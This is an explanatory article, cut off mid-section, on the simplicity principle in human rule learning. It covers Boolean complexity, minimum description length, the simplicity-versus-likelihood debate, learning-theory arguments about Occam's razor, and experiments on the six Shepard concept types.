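# The simplicity principle and minimum description length in human rule learning

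## What is the simplicity principle in human rule learning?

The simplicity principle is the hypothesis that when people learn a general rule from examples, they favour the rule with the shortest description among the many that fit. It also holds that a rule is harder to learn when its shortest description is longer. Psychologists have tested the principle mostly on artificial categories of simple objects, because they can list every possible category of these objects and measure the length of the rule behind each one. The mathematics comes from minimum description length, a method of choosing the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data.

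### Many rules for the same examples

*Bridging Psychology and Mathematics* (Sigman, 2004) explains the simplicity principle with a small world of objects. In a world of this kind, every object might be big or small, red or yellow, and a triangle or a circle, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 objects. A concept divides the eight into those that belong and those that do not. Each object can go in either group, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts.

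Suppose a teacher labels four of the objects, saying that the big red triangle and the small red circle belong to the concept, but the big yellow circle and the small yellow triangle do not. The other four could each belong or not, so 2⁴ = 16 concepts fit the labels. Most people will probably think the rule is "red", but "big triangles and small circles" fits equally well, and the two rules disagree about all four unlabelled objects.

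| Object | Teacher's label | Under "red" | Under "big triangles and small circles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| big red triangle | belongs | in | in |
| small red circle | belongs | in | in |
| big yellow circle | does not belong | out | out |
| small yellow triangle | does not belong | out | out |
| big red circle | none | in | out |
| small red triangle | none | in | out |
| big yellow triangle | none | out | in |
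| small yellow circle | none | out | in |

Taking a vote among the 16 surviving concepts does not help, because eight include the big red circle and eight exclude it, and the same is true of every other unlabelled object. Outside this small example, there are infinitely many candidates. Chater and Vitányi point out in *Simplicity* (2003) that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and infinitely many grammars are compatible with any finite set of sentences. They call this the problem of induction. To generalise at all, a learner has to use something beyond the examples.

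The simplicity principle is the proposal that learners come to the data with a preference for patterns that describe it simply. Chater and Vitányi trace it to the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, who held that the mind both does and should prefer such patterns. These two claims need separate arguments, because people might lean towards short rules even in a world where short rules are usually wrong. Sober (2026) notes in *Ockham's Razor* that philosophers have mostly asked the normative question, whether a scientist has good reason to trust the simpler theory, while the question for psychology is whether people and other organisms in fact use something like the razor.

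### How to measure the length of a rule

The objects have three *features*, size, colour and shape, each with two values. The objects that belong to a concept are its *positive examples* and the rest are its *negative examples*. A *rule* is an explicit condition on features that determines whether any given object belongs to the concept. The rules here use the connectives "and" (conjunction), "or" (disjunction, true when at least one part holds) and "not" (negation). Concepts that such rules can define from two-valued features are called *Boolean concepts*, after the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. Since "yellow" means "not red" here, the words "big", "red" and "triangle", combined with these connectives, are enough to state any of the 256 concepts.

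A *literal* is one mention of a feature in a formula, plain or negated, so "red and not big" has two literals. Any concept with at least one positive example has a formula that simply lists its positive examples. For the concept of red things the list runs:

(big and red and triangle) or (big and red and not triangle) or (not big and red and triangle) or (not big and red and not triangle)

That is twelve literals. The first two brackets differ only in shape, and every object either is a triangle or is not, so shape does no work there and the pair shrinks to "big and red". The last two brackets shrink to "not big and red" for the same reason. Four literals remain:

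(big and red) or (not big and red)

Size is now irrelevant too, so the formula shortens to "red", which has one literal. The rival rule also starts with twelve literals. Removing colour leaves "(big and triangle) or (not big and not triangle)". *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) gives a formula of this form as an example of one with no shorter equivalent. The number of literals in the shortest formula is the concept's *Boolean complexity*, which is 1 for "red" and 4 for its rival. A learner who follows the simplicity principle therefore guesses that the rule is "red".

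Two rules can tie on this measure. If the teacher had labelled both red triangles positive and both yellow circles negative, "red" and "triangle" would have tied at one literal each. The count also depends on which connectives are allowed. With a connective for "exactly when", the four-literal rule becomes "big exactly when triangle", which has two literals. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a paper on machine learning and logical complexity, makes the general point that a shortest description exists only relative to a chosen set of basic operations. Nobody has a quick general method for finding the shortest version of a large formula, so Feldman relied on rules of thumb such as the factoring above.

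### Difficulty, preference and storage

Writers use the name "simplicity principle" for several claims that need different evidence. The *difficulty claim* is that concepts with longer shortest descriptions are harder to learn. The *preference claim* is that people choose the rule with the shortest description among those that fit a given set of examples. The *storage claim*, which is stronger, is that people then remember a compressed description and not the examples themselves. All three appear in the abstract of *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. It suggests that people induce the simplest category consistent with the examples, reports as its chief finding that complex concepts are harder to learn, and concludes that learning involves extracting a simplified generalisation. The chief finding supports the difficulty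 claim, but the other two need further argument.

A typical test of how hard a concept is to learn does not measure whether people prefer simple rules, because the learner sees a label on every object. Feldman's participants, for instance, studied a screen with all the examples in the upper half and all the non-examples in the lower. With eight objects, labels on all eight rule out all but one of the 256 possible concepts. The participants therefore don't choose between concepts, and the experiment measures how well they take in and remember the one they are shown. Someone could find long rules hard to remember and still show no preference for short ones when the examples fit more than one rule.

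A preference for simple explanations also doesn't establish that simple rules are easier to learn. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the preference directly in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*. Their 202 participants saw ten dots scattered around a hidden point and judged which of two shapes contained that point. Participants tended to favour the simpler shape more than its distance from the dots justified. This is good evidence that people prefer simple explanations, but no participant had to master a rule, so the result does not show which rules take longest to learn. People may also want the simplest pattern but fail to find it, which Chater and Vitányi call the search problem. An experimenter who sees only the complicated answer will then underestimate the preference for simplicity.

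The claim about storage is the hardest to establish from behaviour. Sigman took Feldman's results to show that people spontaneously reduce a category to its minimal form and remember it that way. But Feldman recorded the proportion of objects that people classified correctly, and a learner that uses no formulas could produce the same pattern. *Cognitive Thermometers* cites work by Carcassi and Szymanik on artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical connection weights and don't write down a rule. They found that these networks also need more training on Boolean categories with greater logical complexity, though the strength of the correlation varied with the connectives allowed.

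In the opening case, a learner could seem to prefer the short rule without having any rule. Suppose the learner merely memorises the four labelled objects and gives each new object the label of the ones most like it. The big red circle differs in one feature from three labelled objects, two positive and one negative, so this learner calls it positive. The learner's answers for the other three new objects also match the rule "red". A psychologist who saw only those answers would see a clear preference for the short rule.

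Researchers can also ask people what they have learned. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's review, *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), reports one of their own experiments, in which participants worked out how the positions of three switches controlled a light and then described what they had found. Only 2% of the descriptions were shortest Boolean formulas. This is some evidence against the view that people store such formulas, although people's reports may not match what they hold in memory. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that people store something short, because many participants used words other than "and", "or" and "not". One wrote, in effect, that the light comes on when the switches are all on or all off, which is short in English but takes six literals when written with only those three connectives.

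### The study of rules from 1956 to 2000

Perception researchers had a simplicity principle long before concept researchers did. Early in the twentieth century, Max Wertheimer and other Gestalt psychologists proposed the law of *Prägnanz*, which holds that people see the best and simplest overall organisation that conditions allow. In 1953, Hochberg and McAlister tried to quantify the "goodness" of figures. But the law does not translate directly into a count of symbols. In *Prägnanz in visual perception*, Van Geert and Wagemans (2023) object that later writers reduced it to "few elements", when the Gestalt school meant the simplicity of the whole as an observer experiences it.

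The experimental study of rules took shape with Bruner, Goodnow and Austin's *A Study of Thinking* (1956). People could group the things around them in a "near infinitude" of ways but use only a few, and Bruner and his co-authors wanted to know what leads to one grouping over another. They had participants search for rules over a set of 81 cards, which varied in four features with three values each. There are 255 possible conjunctive rules, because each feature either has to take one of its three values or does not matter. That gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations, less the one in which no feature matters. Participants narrowed these down by choosing cards to ask about. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, describe the research of this period as closer to deductive puzzle-solving than to learning from sparse and uncertain evidence.

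People had particular trouble with disjunctions. An efficient way to find a rule such as "red or triangle" is to start with a negative example, which must be neither red nor a triangle, and change one feature at a time to see which changes bring the object into the concept. Bruner and his colleagues found that people mostly searched as if the rule were a conjunction.

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied concepts that use three features and split the eight possible objects into two groups of four. There are 70 such concepts, but they fall into only six types if we ignore which feature plays which part. "Red" belongs to type I, which depends on one feature, and "big triangles and small circles" belongs to type II, which depends on two. An example of type VI is the set of objects with an odd number of the properties big, red and triangular. To classify any object under that rule, a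 person must check all three features. Shepard and his colleagues found that type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. The order was much the same across their studies, whether people classified objects one at a time and learned from feedback or saw all the labeled objects at once and had to formulate a rule.

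A year later, Neisser and Weene proposed that the difficulty of a concept depends on the length of the shortest Boolean description that covers all its instances and nothing else. The proposal does fairly well for rules over one or two features. The rule "red" needs one literal, "red and triangle" needs two, and "red exactly when triangle" needs four when written with "and", "or" and "not", and people find them harder in about that order. According to Feldman, nobody followed up on the proposal.

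One result counted against the idea that a rule's logical length determines how hard it is to learn. People learn "red and triangle" faster than "red or triangle", though both formulas have two literals. To psychologists of the 1960s, this suggested that logical length and mental difficulty were different things, and much of the field's effort went into comparing the two connectives. Feldman later offered another interpretation. Of the four combinations of colour and shape, "and" makes one positive, while "or" makes three positive. Both rules therefore separate one combination from the other three, but with the labels swapped. If people find a rule easier to learn when the smaller group is labelled positive, the advantage of "and" is not evidence against length.

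By then most researchers had left the subject. Epstein (1982), in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, observed that psychologists in the older experiments had assumed that categories have sharp boundaries and that all members share a fixed set of properties, and had used artificial stimuli that fit this assumption. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed in the 1970s that everyday categories do not work this way. People readily judge some members of a category to be better examples than others, but a definition, as psychologists then understood it, treats everything that satisfies it as an equally good member. Prototype theories therefore described a concept as a typical case with a set of usual attributes, and exemplar theories described it as a store of remembered instances. In both, a new object belongs to the category if it is similar enough to the typical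 case or the remembered instances.

These theories handled graded membership well, but they explained little about how people combine simple concepts into complex ones. Rosch's findings were also compatible with rules. Goodman and colleagues observe that a learner who is unsure which of several sharp rules is correct will also give graded responses, with most confidence about the objects that nearly all the rules include. How much of ordinary thought relies on rules remains open; *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, a recent study of rule learning, calls this an "often difficult empirical question".

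Feldman's 2000 paper revived the study of Boolean concepts. It reported that concepts become harder to learn as their Boolean complexity rises, across 41 types of concept, far more than anyone had tested before. Researchers still measure complexity by counting literals. For example, *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* applies the measure to the meanings of words such as "might". Feldman also compared Boolean complexity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print a given object, which connected Neisser and Weene's neglected proposal to the mathematics of data compression.

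## What is minimum description length, and how did psychology come to use it?

Boolean complexity counts the literals in one kind of formula, so it applies only to concepts that such formulas can express. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints an object, and it applies to anything a computer can print. The program runs on a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer if it is given the right program.

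A program a few dozen characters long can print a million binary digits if they repeat 01 from beginning to end. If the digits instead record a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print them, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of a million digits. Fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

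Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this idea in the 1960s. Claude Shannon's earlier information theory derived code lengths from probabilities. An item with probability p gets a code of log₂(1/p) bits, so common items get short codes. That works well for the letters of English, whose frequencies anyone can count, but a one-off object has no frequency. Van der Helm (2020), in *Dubious Claims about Simplicity and Likelihood*, describes Solomonoff's aim as finding "universal" probabilities to use when nobody knows the real ones. Solomonoff reversed Shannon's method by deriving an object's probability from the length of its shortest description, with each extra bit halving the probability.

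The length of a program depends on the programming language, but by the *invariance theorem* the choice of language matters only up to a constant. If K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in languages A and B, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the same for every x. To see why, suppose someone writes an interpreter in A that runs programs written in B. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for x is a program in A that prints x, and c is the length of the interpreter. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a long string. It is far longer than a list of eight labels, though, so the theorem does not free a psychologist from having to choose a language for short rules.

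Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable: no program can work it out for every object. Suppose there were such a program. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The whole program might be a few thousand bits long, including about thirty bits for the number one billion. Yet it would print a string that has no program of a billion bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. Any program that produces an object sets an upper limit on the object's complexity, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists.

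### The two-part code

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which is usable in practice because it does not require a search through all possible programs. The user fixes a code in which every length can be calculated, and then looks for the shortest description in that code. A description has two parts, a hypothesis and whatever else a reader needs to recover the data exactly. The principle is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

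L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already knows H.

For an example, take the objects of the previous section, which vary in size, colour and shape, and add a fourth feature, so that each is also striped or plain. There are now 16 objects. Suppose that all eight red objects belong to a concept, and so does one yellow object, the big striped yellow triangle. The labels follow the rule "red" with one exception. A sender wants to transmit the 16 labels to a receiver who already knows the objects and their order, and the two agree on this code:

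- One bit announces whether a list of labels or a formula follows.
- In a list, each label takes one bit.
- In a formula, each literal takes four bits: one to mark it as a literal, and three to pick it out of the eight possibilities (four features, each plain or negated).
- Each connective takes two bits: one to mark it as a connective, and one to choose between "and" and "or". Connectives come before the parts they join, so the formula needs no brackets.
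- After a formula, one bit indicates whether there is an exception. If there is, four bits name the object, since 16 = 2⁴, and one more bit indicates whether another exception follows.

| Description | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data, given the hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| list of all 16 labels | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| "red or (big and triangle and striped)" | 1 + (4 × 4) + (3 × 2) = 23 | 1 | 24 |
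| "red", plus the named exception | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | 11 |

The labels depend on all four features, so a formula needs at least four literals to fit them exactly. The exact formula takes 24 bits, more than the plain list. The short rule "red" and its exception take 11 bits, so MDL selects "red".

Which description is shortest depends on the data. Each further exception adds five bits, so with two exceptions "red" is still shorter than the list (16 bits against 17), but with three it is longer (21 bits). Repetition can favour the longer formula, because "red" needs a recurring exception to be listed each time it appears. Suppose the sender goes through the same 16 objects three times, with the same labels, and identifies each exception by its position in the sequence. A position among 48 takes six bits, so "red" with three exceptions now takes 27 bits, while the exact formula still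 takes 24.

The same method works for measurements. *Next reading*, a course page from the University of Leipzig, describes a curve whose formula takes about nine symbols. After writing down the formula, one can record each measurement's difference from the curve instead of the measurement itself, which takes fewer digits when the differences are small.

Different codes would give different totals. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the method above "crude two-part MDL" and explains why successful applications need a refined version. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that refined MDL relies on "universal codes", which measure the complexity of a whole class of hypotheses. Such a measure depends less on how a single hypothesis is written down.

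### Description length and probability

Shannon's formula connects description length to probability. If L = −log₂ P, then P = 2^(−L), so a four-bit description corresponds to a probability of 1/16. The probabilities of all the hypotheses must add up to no more than one, a requirement known as the Kraft condition. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) build this condition into their definition of description length in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. It follows that at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to label 16 objects, and at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 of them, about 3%, can be described in the 11 bits used in the example or fewer.

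Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data, called the *posterior*, from its *prior* probability and the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true:

P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D)

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ P(H|D) = L(H) + L(D|H) + log₂ P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the shortest total description has the highest posterior probability. In the example, "red" with its exception is 13 bits shorter than the exact formula. A Bayesian whose probabilities match this code would think "red", as a rule that allows exceptions, 2¹³ = 8,192 times as probable as the exact formula.

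Part of this preference comes from the prior, which gives short hypotheses more probability before any data arrive. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed priors of this kind for scientific laws in 1921. But a Bayesian calculation can favour a simple hypothesis even when the prior does not, because it averages over all the versions of a hypothesis instead of taking the version that fits best. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, traces this "automatic" Occam's razor to work by Edwin Jaynes in 1979 and by Smith and Spiegelhalter in 1980.

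The four labelled objects in the previous section show how averaging works. One hypothesis is that the concept is one of the six with a one-literal rule, and a broader one is that it is any of the 256 possible concepts. The two hypotheses have equal priors, and every concept within each is equally likely. Of the six one-literal rules, only "red" fits the four labels, so the first hypothesis gives those labels a probability of 1/6. Sixteen of the 256 concepts fit, so the second gives them 16/256, or 1/16. The labels therefore favour the narrower hypothesis by a factor of about 2.7. If the other four labels also follow "red", the probabilities become 1/6 and 1/256, and the factor rises to about 43. The broader hypothesis does worse because it spreads its probability over many labellings that did not occur, not because any individual rule lost probability for being long.

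Averaging has the same effect on laws with adjustable numbers. Fowlie compares a quadratic law for a falling object with a cubic law that adds a term in time cubed. The cubic law can always fit at least as well, since setting the extra coefficient to zero gives the quadratic law. Yet four measurements favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120. Most of this factor comes from the third measurement, because the first two roughly fix the quadratic law's two unknowns, while the cubic law still allows a wide range of outcomes. The size of the penalty depends on the prior for the extra coefficient, which Fowlie gives a spread of 50 m/s³. With a spread far below 1 m/s³, the two laws make nearly the same predictions and the data favour neither.

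Evidence that people prefer simpler explanations therefore does not by itself show that they have a prior favouring short descriptions. They may start with no such prior and discount explanations that could have fitted almost any data.

### From mathematics to psychology

Perception researchers had long debated two principles. Under the likelihood principle, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, people see whichever object or event most probably caused the sensory input. The Gestalt school's simplicity principle holds that they see the simplest organisation. In 1996 Nick Chater argued, in *Reconciling simplicity and likelihood principles in perceptual organization*, that the two are equivalent. His argument relied on Kolmogorov complexity and on the conversion between code length and probability. Pothos and Chater (2002) cited this result when they applied the simplicity principle to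 how people group objects into categories without a teacher.

In 2003 Chater and Vitányi proposed simplicity as a possible unifying principle for much of cognitive science. They wanted any answer to the problem of induction to pick out patterns successfully and to explain how people actually think. To argue that simplicity picks out patterns successfully, they relied partly on two mathematical results. The first is that, under quite general conditions, the shortest code for the data is also the most probable under Solomonoff's "universal prior". That prior already favours things with short programs, so a sceptic can accept the result and still ask why anyone should adopt the prior. The second is that predictions based on the shortest code will, with high probability, converge on largely correct ones.

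For the second requirement, they collected findings from several fields. People find items with simple descriptions easier to detect in noise. When people can find more structure in a stimulus, they remember it better and judge it to be less random. The findings also included Feldman's result on Boolean concepts.

One of Chater and Vitányi's examples shows how both parts of the code affect what people see. A small ellipse on a page could be an ellipse that faces the viewer or a larger ellipse of the same proportions that tilts steeply away, but people see the one that faces them. A small change in a steep tilt alters the image a great deal, so a description of the tilted ellipse has to give its angle more precisely, which takes more bits.

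Chater and Vitányi were cautious about testing the principle directly, because the length of a description depends on how the mind represents things, which researchers dispute. The search problem makes testing harder still. They concluded that the principle gives precise predictions only as part of a full model of representation, and perhaps of search as well. This makes the principle hard to refute. When people choose a pattern that looks complicated, a defender can reply that it is simple in the mind's code, or that people failed to find a simpler one.

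### The dispute over simplicity and likelihood

Peter van der Helm has argued for many years that Chater's equivalence does not hold. Probabilities and code lengths can be converted into each other, but that does not mean the two principles start from the same numbers. Helmholtz's principle, as van der Helm understands it, needs the real probabilities of things in the world. Taking −log₂ of these gives *surprisals*. The simplicity principle starts from the complexity C of a description and converts it into an artificial probability, 2^(−C), called a *precisal*. A regular hexagon has a short description even if regular hexagons are rare in the world. Van der Helm compares Chater's claim to treating Newton's F = ma and Einstein's E = mc² as equivalent because each multiplies a mass by something. *Bayesian confusions surrounding simplicity and likelihood in perceptual organization* (2011) frames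 the objection as a difference between the subjective probabilities used in Bayesian models of simplicity and the objective ones that models of Helmholtz's principle need.

Van der Helm also criticises David MacKay's 2003 textbook, which other researchers cite in support of the equivalence. MacKay used the name MDL for *minimum message length*, an earlier method by Wallace and Boulton. That method starts from probabilities and is Bayesian inference expressed as code lengths, so MacKay naturally found no advantage in it over ordinary Bayesian inference. The textbook also contains the averaging argument, which van der Helm finds compelling but limited because it assumes equal priors for the competing hypotheses. Unequal priors could easily reverse the result.

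Many researchers did not accept the objection. Thornton (2014), in *Infotropism as the underlying principle of perceptual organization*, reported that the equivalence was "now widely assumed". Feldman (2004), in *Bayes and the Simplicity Principle in Perception*, interpreted Chater's result as the weaker claim that the two principles tend to agree asymptotically. Feldman looked for a more direct mathematical link between Bayesian inference and a specific simplicity rule.

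Van der Helm's 2020 article was a comment on work by Baingio Pinna and Livio Conti, who had written that the visual object with the shortest description is also the most likely one. Pinna and Conti (2020), in *On the Role of Contrast Polarity*, replied that they had meant this only for their own figures, where in their view simplicity and likelihood make the same predictions. They added that van der Helm could have helped more by pointing out where the predictions differ. They also cited Chater as having proved the equivalence mathematically, but this does not answer van der Helm's objection, because he disputes that proof.

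The disagreement is narrower than its tone suggests. In *Simplicity in perceptual organization* (2015), an article in *The Oxford Handbook of Perceptual Organization*, van der Helm accepts that Bayes' rule can model both principles. He also argues that, in vision, the part of the code that covers the fit between an object and its image yields probabilities close to the real ones. For example, the tilted ellipse produces that exact image from only a narrow range of angles, so it needs a longer description and is less likely to be the cause. No similar argument shows that simple objects are more common than complicated ones.

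Van der Helm is right on the narrower point. The conversion gives every code a matching set of probabilities, but these need not be the probabilities of things in the world. In rule learning, then, someone who guesses "red" may favour short rules as such, or may have learned from experience that categories often depend on a single feature.

### Are short hypotheses more likely to be true?

The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that, other things being equal, the simplest available hypothesis is the most likely to be true, and that this principle does not rest on anything more basic. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) writes that he knows of no "serious foundation" for this belief, however one defines simplicity. He points out that the world contains both simple and complex things, and that the simple parts often combine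 into complex wholes. He also questions whether scientists have to choose one hypothesis when several fit the data, since they can report what each one predicts.

The *no-free-lunch theorems* of machine learning give the sceptics a mathematical argument. For every learning method, there are situations in which it does badly and another method does well. The 16 concepts that fit the four labelled objects are a small example, since half of them include any given unlabelled object and half exclude it. If all 16 are equally likely to be the true concept, a learner who guesses "red" will on average be right about half of the unlabelled objects, and so will a learner who guesses "big triangles and small circles". Anyone who thinks "red" is the better guess must think that some of the 16 are more likely than others.

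Learning theory offers a defence that does not assume that the truth is simple. An influential version is due to Anselm Blumer and colleagues, who published it in 1987. Suppose a learner sees n examples drawn at random, and picks the shortest rule that fits them all. A bad rule is unlikely to fit many random examples by luck, and since there are few short rules, it is unlikely that any bad short rule will do so. Yang and colleagues state the result as a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

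error ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where L is the length of the chosen rule in bits, and the error is the probability that the rule misclassifies a new example from the same source. Take 100 examples and δ = 0.05. If the chosen rule takes 5 bits, like "red" in the code above, its error is at most about 6.5%. For a 23-bit rule the bound is about 19%.

But the argument works only because there are few short rules. As Judea Pearl observed in 1978, any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results. A learner could draw up a short list of very long rules before seeing the data, and would get the same guarantee if one of them fitted. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann made this point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which uses small sets of complex hypotheses. A rule's length also depends on the language used to write it, since any rule can be short in a language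 designed for it.

Sterkenburg accepts these criticisms and bases the defence on the simplicity of classes of hypotheses, measured by the *VC dimension*, which is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of objects that the class can label in every possible way. With eight objects and three features, the class of all 256 concepts has a VC dimension of 8, because it contains every labelling of all eight. The six one-literal rules have a VC dimension of 2. They can label a big red triangle and a big yellow triangle in all four ways, but three objects have eight possible labellings, and six rules can produce at most six of them.

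A class of rules with a lower VC dimension needs fewer examples before a rule's performance on them reliably predicts its performance on new cases. No number of examples guarantees this for a class with an infinite VC dimension. So a learner who wants the guarantee has a reason to keep the class simple, but simplicity in this sense can differ from having a short formula. The curves y = sin(αx) have a short formula with only one adjustable number, yet as classifiers they have an infinite VC dimension.

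The guarantee concerns only how close the learner gets to the best rule in the class. If the class contains no good rule, even the best one will do badly, and a smaller class is more likely to have this problem. In a 2026 sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg extends the defence to learners who consider many classes at once and trade fit against simplicity. Such a learner gives each class a weight, with the weights adding up to no more than one, and then minimises the error on the examples plus a penalty. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

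√((VC dimension − log w − log δ) / m)

where w is the weight of the class and m the number of examples. The penalty shrinks as examples accumulate, so a large sample can justify a more complex class. The theory does not settle how to divide the hypotheses into classes or which classes deserve the most weight. Those choices have to come from what the learner already knows.

This defence also improves on a guarantee that predictions will eventually converge on the truth, because a learner can meet that guarantee without ever generalising. Sterkenburg discusses a learner that memorises every example and answers "no" to anything new. If there are only countably many possible objects, its error still tends to zero as examples accumulate. The penalty above comes from a bound that holds for a sample of any given size.

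Manski denies that there is good reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg's argument is compatible with this view because it does not require that they are. That argument gives a learner a reason to limit flexibility, but it does not show that the shortest rule consistent with a few examples is probably correct.

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Yang and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using language models that solve a problem by breaking it into smaller ones and writing out every step. In the training problems, the result of an inner step sometimes happened to equal the final answer, so a model could learn to copy that result instead of working out the answer. Such a shortcut can be shorter than the real rule and fit every training example. The models remained accurate on new problems like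 those in training but failed on ones only modestly longer.

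## Are rules with shorter formulas learned faster?

The guarantees of learning theory apply to any learner, so they don't establish whether people find short rules easier to learn. To find out, psychologists teach people rules of different lengths and count their mistakes. Most of these experiments build on the six types of concept that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied in 1961.

### The six Shepard types

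The table gives one concept of each type. "Yellow", "small" and "circle" again mean "not red", "not big" and "not triangle".

| Type | The four positive examples | In words |
|---|---|---|
| I | big red triangle, big red circle, small red triangle, small red circle | red |
| II | big red triangle, big yellow triangle, small red circle, small yellow circle | big triangles and small circles |
| III | big red triangle, big red circle, small red triangle, big yellow circle | red, but with the big yellow circle in place of the small red one |
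| IV | big red triangle, big red circle, small red triangle, big yellow triangle | at least two of big, red and triangular |
| V | big red triangle, big red circle, small red triangle, small yellow circle | red, but with the small yellow circle in place of the small red one |
| VI | big red triangle, small red circle, big yellow circle, small yellow triangle | an odd number of the properties big, red and triangular |

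Swapping one feature for another, or one value of a feature for the other, gives a different concept of the same type, so "big" and "yellow" are also type I concepts. Of the 70 possible concepts, six are type I, six type II, 24 type III, eight type IV, 24 type V and two type VI.

Type II is an *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the table's example, an object belongs if it is big or a circle, but not both. Types III, IV and V involve all three features, but in each of the table's examples the rule "red" classifies six of the eight objects correctly, which leaves two exceptions to remember.

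In the first of the 1961 studies, participants guessed the group of each object as it appeared, and the researchers counted the errors each person made before reaching a set standard of accuracy. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the objects were geometrical shapes in one study and everyday things in another, the three features sometimes belonged to one object and sometimes to separate ones, and the names of the two groups changed. Throughout, Type I was easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V together, and then Type VI. This order applies to a person's first encounter with each type, since practice on earlier problems had more complicated effects.

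Type II's position was surprising because many psychologists of the time thought that people learn categories by *cue conditioning*, gradually associating each feature with a response. Such a learner should do badly on type II because no single feature helps. Half of the big objects belong to the category and half do not, and the same is true of every other feature value. Types III, IV and V should be easier, because one feature gives the right answer for six of the eight objects. Learning by *stimulus generalisation*, in which a response to one object spreads to similar objects, leads to the same prediction. Every object has three neighbours that differ from it in one feature, and in type II two of the three carry the opposite label.

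People nevertheless learned type II with fewer errors than types III, IV and V. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that participants had learned to attend to the two relevant features and ignore the third, which is impossible when all three matter. According to *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, a later survey of performance on the same tasks, the 1961 researchers described their participants as choosing hypotheses and applying rules, possibly with the help of words.

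### The 1994 replication

The original error data came from only six people, and the published totals did not show how learning progressed. In *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated the task with 120 students at Indiana University. The objects were squares or triangles, large or small, filled with solid or dotted lines. Each student learned two of the six types, so 40 students learned each type. On each trial, the student assigned an object on a computer screen to one of two categories, and the computer then gave the correct answer. A student finished after four consecutive sets of eight trials without an error, or after 400 trials.

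| Type | Errors over all 400 trials | Errors in trials 17–32 | Errors in trials 65–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| II | 3.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| III | 6.1% | 28.6% | 8.1% |
| IV | 6.5% | 29.5% | 14.8% |
| V | 7.5% | 33.1% | 10.6% |
| VI | 14.3% | 34.1% | 21.7% |

These averages assume that students would have made no more errors after finishing. An average of 1% over 400 trials is about four mistakes per student, and 14.3% is about 57. The students made significantly fewer errors on type I than on type II, fewer on type II than on types III, IV and V, and fewer on those than on type VI. Types III, IV and V did not differ significantly from one another. Students did better on their second problem than on their first, but the types ranked in the same order on both.

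The replication also measured how many trials students needed to finish each type. On average, they needed 44 for type I, 85 for type II, and between 122 and 134 for types III, IV and V. Each count includes a final run of at least 32 trials without errors, so the typical student had type I right after about a dozen trials. Only six of the 240 attempts failed, four of them on type VI.

Within types III, IV and V, some objects were harder than others. In the type V example above, the small red circle and the small yellow circle are exceptions to the only one-feature rule that nearly works. Nosofsky and colleagues found that students made the most errors on exceptions of this kind. This is consistent with a learner who starts with a simple rule and then adds exceptions, but it doesn't prove that students learned this way, because all the models tested in the same article predicted the pattern.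 The model that fitted the learning curves best, ALCOVE, stores individual examples and learns how much attention to give each feature.

Researchers have replicated the order of the six types many times, with larger samples and different stimuli (Houser, 2024, *A boundedly rational model for category learning*). The software package catlearn, which is used to test models of category learning, includes the 1994 results as the data set *nosof94*. Its documentation treats them as a benchmark, partly because of these independent replications.

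But the order depends on what the objects look like. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, gave the six types to 288 participants using features that people find hard to attend to separately. The brightness and saturation of a colour are a standard example. Type II was now harder than types III, IV and V, even though the concepts had the same logical structure and therefore the same shortest formulas. The length of a formula can therefore predict difficulty only if people can pick out the features in it.

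### Feldman's calculation

Shepard and his colleagues had speculated that logical complexity might explain the order, but Feldman was the first to show an exact match, in 2000. The calculation shortens the list of positive examples, as in the earlier example of "red". With D features and P positive examples, the list has D × P literals, so each of the six types starts with twelve literals.

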